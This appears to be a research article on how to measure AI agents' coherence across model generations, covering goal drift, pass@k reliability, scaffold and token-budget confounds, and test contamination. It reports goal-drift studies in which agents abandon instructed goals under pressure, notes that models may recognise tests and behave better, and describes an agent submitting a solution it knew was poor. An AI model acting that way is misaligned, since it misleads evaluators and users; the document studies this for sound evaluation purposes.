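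An agent that lacks a skill can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skills it has. But if it measures no better than chance, the best result its skills allow equals the random result, so the formula divides by zero. An agent that does nothing gets no score, because Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that the model failed to complete. If they had counted a missing tower as 0 cm, the idle agent in the example would have scored (0 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or −8.3. A tester should report unfinished runs, since excluding them hides some of the clearest failures.

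The method also assumes that agents try harder on the small tasks. An agent that is equally careless on the small tasks and the full task will seem to have poor skills and full goal-directedness. A coherent agent can also score below 1. For example, if developers trained a model to finish quickly, it could be weighing a slightly taller tower against the time needed to measure. Subtracting a set amount from the final height for each measurement, such as 0.05 cm, would specify how the model should make that trade-off.

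### Goal drift

An agent may start with the right goal and gradually abandon it, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The agent then received emails and news articles that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, but none that ordered it to change. In the control, the same model pursued the same goal without that pressure.

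If the agent puts 80% of its available money into the right shares in the control run and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Over 20 pairs of runs per setting, models with a plain instruction to maximise profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, while those told to minimise emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent to ignore the other goal and spend its whole budget reduced drift significantly in every case. Unspent money counts as drift, so some of that improvement may have come from the instruction to spend.

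In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. A second score measured how many of the old, high-emission shares it failed to sell. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens, and it rarely failed to sell the old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Replacing the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length mostly produced much less drift, but when the agent's earlier replies were replaced with nonsense, drift increased as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

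Subtracting the control run largely prevents missing skills from counting as drift. An agent that can't tell clean companies from dirty ones buys both kinds in both runs, so it scores close to 0. Its score is usually slightly above 0 because each pair of runs is scored for drift away from the goal but not towards it. If the agent's share of right purchases is 40% or 60% by chance in each run, a quarter of the pairs show a drift of 0.2 and the rest show none, for an average of 0.05. An agent that stops buying only under pressure gets a high score, equal to its share of right purchases in the control run. An agent that buys nothing in either run scores 0, the same as a perfectly loyal agent.

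*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure to abandon profit, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. The newer models then took over the portfolio and transcript from a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the history included a long phase with a different goal.

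Their score has no control run. At each step it is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right shares − money in wrong shares)/total budget.

An agent scores 0.5 if it never invests, and about 0.5 if it can't tell the shares apart or deliberately splits its money between the two goals. The score also depends heavily on the holdings the agent inherits. If it starts with $90 million in the wrong shares and puts $10 million into the right ones each quarter for ten quarters, its drift is still 0.47 at the end, although every purchase served the goal. Menon and colleagues saw this pattern in several models, which bought the right shares but did not sell the old ones. They count it as drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings. With a less explicit prompt, GPT-5 mini also failed to follow the goal fully, so some apparent drift may be a reasonable reading of vague instructions.

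In another environment, an agent sorted hospital patients by whether they had insurance, while messages urged it to put the sickest first. The score was the fraction of pairs in the wrong order, so a random queue would average 0.5. Most newer models recovered from an inherited history in this environment, including some that had not recovered in the task involving shares. A tester should therefore try more than one kind of task before concluding that a model holds on to its goals.

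### Reliability from one attempt to the next

Many tests of agents record only success or failure. When an agent repeats such a test, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that an agent can produce but does not produce consistently. The gap can't be measured with only one run per task, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many published scores are based on a single run.

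*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each:

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Estimated chance of 20 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.3%, but second on the chance of 20 successes, at 46.9%. Its successes were concentrated in tasks it could do nearly every time.

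GPT-5.2 failed all 20 attempts on 77 tasks, succeeded in all 20 on 44, and had mixed results on the other 386. Those 44 tasks are 8.7% of the total. The figure in the table is higher, at 11.8%, because the published estimate raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. This overstates an agent's reliability, since a task with 19 successes still contributes 0.36.

A high pass@k does not always show ability. An agent that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 99.7% chance of answering correctly at least once in 20 attempts. Failing every attempt doesn't prove inability either, particularly when there are few. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 73% chance of failing three times in a row.

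The choice of tasks to include can change the conclusion. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on planning and optimisation problems, with three attempts at each. They break down as follows:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Medium | 41 | 23 | 12 | 6 |
| Hard | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 |

The share of tasks with mixed results hardly changes, from 34% on easy tasks to 29% on hard ones, so users will see mixed results about as often on both. By that measure, the agent is no less consistent on harder tasks. But among the tasks it solved at least once, the share it always solved falls from 39% to 9%, so the agent is less dependable on the hard tasks within its reach.

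If the tester reports only the difference between pass@k and pass^k, an agent that fails every attempt looks perfectly consistent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash never succeeded in three attempts on 18 analytical tasks, so its gap was 0. On 48 other tasks, it succeeded every time on 31% and at least once on 54%, so its gap was 0.23 and it looked less reliable than on the tasks it couldn't do.

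*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes reliability measures that are intended to be independent of ability. It defines an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A success rate of 90% gives 0.64, and 50% gives 0. In practice, an agent with a true success rate of 50% averages above 0, because its observed success rate varies by chance. Its average score is 1 divided by the number of attempts, which is 0.2 for five attempts and 0.05 for 20. The paper reports that, across 15 models, reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months.

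Rabanser and colleagues also score whether an agent takes similar steps each time, uses similar resources, and predicts its own success. An agent that immediately gives up and says its chance of success is zero gets full marks on all three measures. They accept that a weak system can be reliable within its limits, but a buyer still needs to see the success rate beside the reliability score.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two settings of one agent by counting the tasks that are consistently solved under only one of them. Suppose 12 tasks are consistently solved only with a new prompt, and 3 only with the old one. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. The other tasks don't affect this figure. The paper also uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successful attempts on each task,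 so it can detect an improvement from one success in three attempts to two.

### Telling a missing skill from a failure to use it

The control agents for these measures are one that does nothing and one that tries but lacks a skill the task needs:

| Measure | Does nothing | Lacks a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence (squared error) | 0 | 0 if it always makes the same mistake, 0.5 if it guesses |
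| Goal-directedness (Everitt and colleagues) | No score, because unfinished runs don't count | 1 if it fully uses its other skills, undefined if it can do no better than chance |
| Drift in purchases (Arike and colleagues) | High if idle only under pressure, 0 if idle in both runs | Close to 0 |
| Drift (Menon and colleagues) | 0.5 | About 0.5 if it can't tell the shares apart |
| Outcome consistency (Rabanser and colleagues) | 1 | 1 if it always fails |
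| pass@k minus pass^k | 0 | 0 if it always fails |

A tester can't identify either agent from any single number in the table, so the tester has to follow up the failures. Suppose an agent attempts 100 long tasks 20 times each. It always succeeds on 30, sometimes succeeds on 45 and never succeeds on 25. For each of the 25 tasks it never completes, the tester first asks the agent for a written plan, to check that it knows the steps. The tester then leads it through those steps in a single conversation about as long as the original task. If the agent now completes 10 of the 25, it had the skills for those tasks but did not combine them unaided. The other 15 probably require something it can't do.

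For the 45 tasks with mixed results, the tester measures how often the agent completes each step when given that step alone. If a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it should finish about 60% of its attempts (0.95¹⁰), assuming that mistakes are independent and that it never corrects them. Occasional slips are then enough to explain a success rate near 60%. If the agent finishes only 30%, something goes wrong when it combines the steps, and the tester may be able to tell from the transcripts whether it stopped checking its work, copied an earlier mistake or began pursuing a different goal.

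## Comparing model generations when tools, prompts and budgets have changed

To find out whether newer models are more coherent, a tester has to compare an older agent with a newer one, and the two usually differ in much more than the model. The newer agent probably has a different scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and prompts and runs it in a loop. Its reasoning setting may be higher, and its token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write, may be ten times as large. If the newer agent contradicts itself less often, any of these changes could be the reason.

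### Two fair comparisons

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes two ways to evaluate agents. Testers can put every model in the same standard scaffold to see how the models differ, or run each model in a leading product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to see the best performance people can currently get from it.

Using the same scaffold for every model isolates the model's effect, but the scaffold may suit some models better than others. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Using either scaffold for every model would have favoured one company's models. A shared scaffold can also favour one generation over another, if its instructions helped the older model stay on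 task but hinder the newer one.

Using the best scaffold for each model measures the whole system, but the result depends on how hard the testers looked for a good scaffold. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good for a model, and chance moves each score by about 4 points. The best of the ten will score about 6 points above the model's true level on average. A tester who tries ten scaffolds for the new model and one for the old will therefore find an average improvement of about 6 points even if the models are equally good.

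To avoid this, the tester should try the same number of scaffolds for each model, choose between them on one set of tasks, and report the score on another. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, separates its tasks this way, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On separate tasks, the gain from matching scaffolds to models may be small. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds. Choosing a scaffold for each model on training tasks kept the average score on new tasks within 0.14 points of the score with a single shared scaffold, though it raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points.

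### Running both models in both scaffolds

If the tester can afford it, a crossed design answers both questions at once. In this invented example, the score is the percentage of test items on which an agent's choices are consistent:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from the new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| New model | 65 | 85 | 20 |
| Gain from the new model | 5 | 15 | |

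Someone who compares only last year's agent with this year's sees a rise from 60 to 85, a gain of 25 points. The new model contributes 5 of those points in the old scaffold and 15 in the new one. The difference between these two figures is the interaction:

85 − 70 − 65 + 60 = 10.

These 10 points appear only when the new model runs in the new scaffold, so they don't belong to either one alone.

The tester should report all four scores, the model's gain in each scaffold, and the interaction. If readers need a single figure for the model, the average of 5 and 15, which is 10, is reasonable. The scaffold's average gain is 15, and the two averages add up to the total improvement of 25. But saying that the model accounts for 40% of the improvement would leave out that its gain is three times as large in one scaffold as in the other.

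An interaction is also harder to measure than a gain, because it combines the errors of four scores. With 100 independent items behind each score, the interaction of 10 has a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 28. The tester would need about 630 items per score for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size. Using the same items for all four scores usually reduces the number needed, since some items are hard for every agent.

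If six things have changed, a fully crossed design needs 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Fourteen are enough to get two estimates of each change's effect: the old agent, the new agent, the old agent with each change made separately, and the new agent with each change undone separately. If the two estimates for a change differ greatly, that change deserves a fuller comparison.

A real case is more extreme than the invented one. *CORE-Bench Hard* ranks agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Two generations of Claude Opus scored as follows in CORE-Agent, which the leaderboard's team built, and in Claude Code:

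| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

The newer model did 9 points worse in one scaffold and 36 points better in the other, an interaction of 44 points. Each score comes from a single run on 45 tasks, so the 9-point drop amounts to four tasks and could be due to chance. The interaction is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

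The leaderboard's team does not know the cause. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests that the Claude 4.5 models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but held back stronger ones.

### How much scaffolds usually matter

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found almost no benefit from running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code rather than in a simple loop called ReAct. The paper compares agents by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent succeeds half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat METR's own Triframe in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

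These results are compatible with those from CORE-Bench, because a scaffold's advantage depends on which scaffold it is compared with. METR compared Claude Code with a general-purpose loop, while CORE-Agent had been written for a particular benchmark and for earlier models. The tasks also differed.

The effect of changing scaffolds varies widely in other comparisons. In nine of the ten models that Yao and colleagues tested, average scores varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across scaffolds. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 25.9 in one scaffold and 65.1 in another. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines a leaderboard for software repair. Scores there typically spanned 15.6 points among entries with the same model but different scaffolds, 12.0 among entries with the same scaffold but different models, and 5.4 among repeat entries with the same model and scaffold. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*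 (2026) finds that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects.

The choice of models may explain part of this disagreement. If a study includes both very weak and very strong models, the differences between them will be much larger than any scaffold effect. Successive versions of one model differ less, so a scaffold effect of 10 points can exceed the difference between generations.

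*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) rates the reliability of benchmark rankings from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). On nine benchmarks, rankings of model–scaffold pairs scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.148 and 0.841. A model's fit with one scaffold is useful information for someone buying the pair, but a source of error for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

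Adding tasks does not remove this error. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking is still only

V(model) / (V(model) + V(fit)/n),

where V(model) is the variance between models, V(fit) is the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.50 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two or 0.86 with six. Most of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and none had more than three. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would have improved their model rankings by at most 0.10. A tester comparing generations will therefore often learn more from a third scaffold than from another hundred tasks.

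### METR's re-estimates

A trend across generations can also change when the testers revise the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved the runs from METR's own software, Vivaria, to a more widely used framework called Inspect. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, including these:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
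|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times GPT-4's before the revision and 59 times afterwards, although neither model had improved. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised the implied yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The estimates are uncertain, with a 95% interval for GPT-5 of 117 to 480 minutes, and the new trend is based on fewer models.

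METR checked the effect of the software by running five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria, the old system, and Inspect, the new one. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's was 94 and 78. Task-by-task comparisons confirmed that both models did significantly better in Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer in Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122 in Vivaria, though this difference could be chance. Sonnet 4.5's horizon is therefore 13 times GPT-4o's in Vivaria and 27 times in Inspect. A tester who kept GPT-4o's old result and ran only Sonnet 4.5 in Inspect would get a ratio of 18, which is wrong for both systems.

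Even a change in the analysis can affect generations differently. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so comparisons between the strongest models are especially uncertain. Testers who revise a coherence test should rerun the older models under the new version. If that is impossible, they should run at least a few models under both versions and publish both sets of scores.

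### Token budgets

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that a tight token budget can hide much of the progress between generations. Raising the budget on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI measures these horizons at an 80% chance of success, while METR usually uses 50%. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first, and newer models make better use of extra tokens.

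Budgets matter much less on some tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models the same scaffold and raised the budget beyond what published tests typically allow:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
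| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks probably gained little because their usual budgets were already generous. METR similarly found that raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon.

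McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, giving them all the same scaffold and budget. On every benchmark except HealthBench, newer models succeeded more consistently across repeated attempts at tasks within their reach, and a better scaffold or larger budget can't explain this. But an attempt could include up to 999 submissions, and on most benchmarks one correct submission was enough for success. A user who accepts the agent's first answer would see less consistency than these results suggest.

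Testers should run a coherence test of long tasks at several token budgets and plot each generation's score against tokens. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is only a lower limit on what the model could reach with more tokens. The same budget may also allow less work in one scaffold than in another, because some scaffolds use far more tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while success rates for the same model stayed within 8 points of each other. Testers should therefore report how many runs used up their token budget.

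### Settings that differ unnoticed

Reasoning settings are easy to mismatch. *Workerville* (2026), a study of agent safety, turned reasoning off for five models but left Gemini-3.1-Pro at its default setting of high. Reasoning more than doubled GPT-5.4-Nano's pass rate on the strict test by Ajayi and colleagues, so a mismatch like this could be mistaken for a difference between models. It is hard to predict which model a mismatch will favor, because Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

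The same reasoning setting can also mean different things for different models. In the tests by Kapoor and colleagues, "high" gave Anthropic's models 4,096 reasoning tokens, while OpenAI does not disclose how many tokens its settings allow. The setting can also be lost before it reaches the model. Epoch AI found that this made GPT-OSS perform the same at all three reasoning levels through one provider. The tester should check how many reasoning tokens each model actually used.

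Temperature settings cause a similar problem. Epoch AI lists defaults of 0, 0.5 and 1 in common programs for running the same benchmark, and some newer models no longer accept a temperature setting. Suppose an old and a new model would each choose A over B 90% of the time at a temperature of 1. If the tester runs the old model at 0, it chooses A every time. Two answers from the new model, which runs only at 1, agree just 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The new model looks less consistent, although the two have the same preferences. The tester can fix this by rerunning the old model at 1.

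That is possible only while the old model is available. METR could not re-estimate some models because their developers had withdrawn them. In the invented example, the score of 70 is missing if nobody ran the old model in the new scaffold before it was withdrawn. The tester can still run the new model in the old scaffold and report a gain of 5 from the model followed by 20 from the scaffold, but can't calculate the interaction. Testers should therefore keep old scaffolds working, save every raw answer, and run old models in the new scaffold before they are withdrawn. Even a model that is still available may have changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice.

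Answer parsers, the programs that extract an agent's answer from its text, can reject one model's style and accept another's. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers from Codex and Claude Code because they contained spaces or line breaks. In another test, Kapoor and colleagues found that the benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent found nothing, while the scaffold's were to give an answer and mark it as a failure. Some models explained why they had no answer, and the parser treated the explanation as an answer.

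Grading errors can matter more as agents improve. On CORE-Bench, correcting the grading raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%, partly because the agent had found valid methods the graders hadn't expected. No other entry on the leaderboard has a hand-checked score, so comparing this 95% with another agent's automatic score would exaggerate the difference.

A test for circular preferences needs three readable answers for each triple of options, so if the parser can't read 8% of a model's answers, the test loses about 22% of the triples (1 − 0.92³). The remaining triples may also be unusually easy. If a model writes "it depends" whenever two options are close, dropping those answers will make it look more coherent. The tester should report the share of unreadable answers for each model and read a sample of them by hand.

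### Coherence supplied by the scaffold

Some scaffolds make an agent more consistent without changing the model. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time, so two of its answers agree 68% of the time. A scaffold that asks five times and returns the majority answer will return A 94% of the time, and two of its answers will agree 89% of the time. METR's Triframe uses a related method. Before each step, several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one.

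A memory can even eliminate circular preferences. For example, a program could record the choices of the control agent that tosses a coin for every answer. If the agent has already chosen A over B and B over C, the program answers A over C without asking the agent. The combined system never produces a circle, although its ranking is random. Clearing the memory reveals this randomness, because the next session will probably produce a different ranking.

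There is a good case for counting this coherence as the agent's own. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines an agent as a model together with its scaffold, and the two act in the world together. A trader trying to run a money pump has to deal with the whole system, and a record of past trades protects that system as well as a good memory inside the model would. Similarly, a system that steadily pursues a harmful goal is no safer when the goal is stored in a file rather than in the model.

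The argument against crediting the model with coherence supplied by its scaffold is that the model loses that coherence when it is moved to another scaffold. Someone who wants to know what training did to a model, or how it will behave in products not yet built, should not give it credit for a voting rule. Wang, Zhao and Ding cite research which found that a score reflects the model only if the scaffold leaves the decisions to it, a condition that the program completing the coin-tosser's ranking does not meet.

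Each answer is right for a different question. A claim about a product should include its scaffold, and a claim about a model should hold in several scaffolds, including one without memory or voting. The distinction is harder to draw when the model writes its own memory, such as a to-do list. The decisions in the list are the model's, but having the list may keep it following them after it has reason to stop. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan and realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, but it followed the plan at the expense of its goal and submitted the solution anyway.

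A tester can separate the two by removing one tool at a time. Wang, Zhao and Ding built a scaffold for this, which lets them switch off planning or the summarising of old messages and leave the rest unchanged. The tester can also secretly replace a step in the to-do list with one that works against the user's goal. If the agent notices and corrects the step in 45 of 50 runs, the model is keeping track of the goal itself. If it carries out the step in 45 of 50, its apparent steadiness came mostly from the list.

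## Keeping training data and test awareness from distorting the comparison

Even when two models run in the same scaffold with the same budget and settings, their scores may not be comparable. The newer model's training data may have included the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Its developers may have trained it to give consistent answers. It may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Any of these can raise its score without making it more coherent in ordinary use.

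### How contamination makes answers look coherent

In the simplest case, a model has memorised the test. If a paper publishes one model's ranking of 500 outcomes, a later model that has memorised the ranking can use it to compare any two of them without its answers forming a circle, even though the ranking came from another model. Test items also spread because researchers reuse them. Ajayi and colleagues, for instance, built their ladders from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*.

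Famous paradoxes cause a different problem, because textbooks explain the right answer. In the Linda problem, Tversky and his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A model trained on explanations of the Linda problem can answer it correctly without applying the same reasoning to other cases.

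A tester can check whether a model is reciting a memorized answer to the Linda problem by removing the conjunction from the options. If the options are "a bank teller" and "active in the feminist movement", Linda's description makes the second more likely, and a model that still picks the first is probably reciting. Having the problem in the training data can also lower a model's score, because textbooks report that most people give the incoherent answer, and the model may imitate those people.

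Memorized outcomes distort tests of stated probabilities. A model that has memorized how a share price moved on a certain day can give a probability of 1 to every range that contains the result and 0 to every other range. No Dutch book exists against those answers. Suppose two models both average an arbitrage profit of 0.020 on questions whose outcomes they haven't memorized. If the newer model has memorized 40% of the outcomes in the test, its average falls to 0.012, and it looks much more coherent than the older one. Reporting accuracy alongside the profit doesn't reveal the problem, since memorized outcomes improve accuracy too.

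Newer models are more exposed to published tests because their training ended later. The training data for a 2024 model can't include *Utility Engineering*, which came out in 2025, but the training data for a 2026 model may include the paper, its data and other researchers' discussions of both. Older paradoxes, such as the Allais paradox, are an exception because they could have appeared in any language model's training data. A comparison between generations on these paradoxes therefore depends on how well each generation recalls them.

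### Measured contamination in coding tests

Some of the clearest measurements come from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set of 500 software faults. The faults and their repairs are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, to draw out details they could know only from training. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

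Memory also helped models pass unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's history. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

The best scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks, whether through weak checks, luck or memory.

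Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much familiarity is worth. They made altered copies of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which the software behaves exactly as before but looks different. They reworded the problem, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part that contained the fault. A name such as "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The share of tasks solved fell for all four models:

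| Model | Original tasks | Altered copies | Fall | Fall from renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points | 7.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points | 6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points | Not tested |

Gemini's fall is not comparable with the others, because the researchers gave it only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation.

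Strange names might make any task harder. To check, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) in both the original and the altered form. This supports the memory explanation but doesn't settle it. On the older tasks, the alterations reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. A similar drop on the new tasks would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of steps the model took is better evidence. Alterations increased it by 76% on the older tasks and by only 8% on the new ones.

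Even so, the fall doesn't measure cheating, because some of it may reflect useful familiarity with popular software, which also helps human programmers work faster. Tests of what a model remembers need similar caution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites research in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench projects and up to 53% for other projects. Only the difference between these rates suggests an effect specific to SWE-bench.

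We can infer little from these figures about how much contamination raises coherence scores. A model can memorise the published repair for a coding task, but a question about kayaks and cars has no correct answer to memorise. Questions about past events are more like coding tasks, because a model may have memorised the outcome. Contamination is also harder to detect in a coherence test. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared models' successful solutions with the published ones and found too little overlap for word-for-word copying, but this method doesn't work when the whole answer is the letter "A".

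Rewording the problem lowered the score of only one of the three models tested, by 2 points, while renaming lowered all three scores by at least 6. This finding probably carries over to coherence tests, so a tester who only paraphrases a published question may leave most of the familiar material in place.

### Defences against contamination

The first defence is to generate new items from a rule. For a test like Allais's, a program draws two prizes, x and a larger one, y, and two probabilities, p and q, that add up to less than 1. The agent then faces two choices:

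- x for certain, or a gamble that pays y with probability p, x with probability q and otherwise nothing
- x with probability 1 − q, or y with probability p

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the x side both times or the y side both times, unless it is indifferent. With prizes of $310 and $420, p = 0.2 and q = 0.7, the second choice is between a 30% chance of $310 and a 20% chance of $420. A model may still recognise the pattern and match its answers on principle. To detect this, the tester can sometimes raise the $420 prize to $900 in the second choice only. An agent that took the certain $310 then has a good reason to switch, and one that never switches is probably following the textbook advice without considering the prizes.

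For stated probabilities, the tester can use events that happened after training ended, as Andrews and Sarkar did with share prices. The events must come after the last training of every model in the comparison, and the models must not have access to the web. Even then, a model may have seen parts of the new material before, because new software projects, for example, often reuse old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 projects created after three older models' reported training dates and flagged between 68 and 82 of them, depending on the model, as showing strong signs of memorisation. Its threshold would flag about 29 by chance, so the real number is lower. Similarly, a question about next month's election may have nearly the same answer as one about the last election.

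A private test set is the third defence. OpenAI recommends that experts write tests privately, and that anyone who publishes a test protect it with a password or include a canary string. Developers can search for this distinctive marker to find the test and remove it from their training data. But sending private questions to a company's model reveals them to the company. The safest course is to use each question for only one round of comparisons, then publish it so that others can check the work.

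Testers can use altered copies of public items to estimate contamination as well as avoid it, by subtracting the score on the copies from the score on the originals. They should also make altered copies of some newly written items and subtract any gap between those scores from the estimate, because that gap comes from the alteration. Preference questions need particular care because an alteration can change something the agent cares about.
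Changing a kayak to a canoe probably won't, but changing it to a motorboat may.

Finally, the tester can rerun old models on the new items. In this invented example, the score is the share of triples in which the model's choices form a circle:

| | Published items | New items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, trained before publication | 12% | 14% | 2 points |
| New model, trained afterwards | 3% | 9% | 6 points |

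The old model can't have memorised the published items, so its 2 points show that the new ones are slightly harder. The new model's other 4 points are an estimate of contamination. Its lead over the old model shrinks from 9 points on the published items to 5 on the new ones. The 4-point estimate assumes that harder items add the same number of points to both models. If they instead multiply each model's circles by the same factor, contamination accounts for 5.5 points.

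### Coherence as a training target

New items don't help if developers have trained a model on the rule behind them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should do something close to this. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't detect a model that tells one user yes and another no because they hold different opinions. Pres and colleagues propose scoring related answers together and maximising

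ordinary training score + λ × average consistency score,

where a set of answers earns 0 if it is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and λ sets how much consistency matters. The rule could penalise circular preferences, or probabilities that don't add up to 100%.

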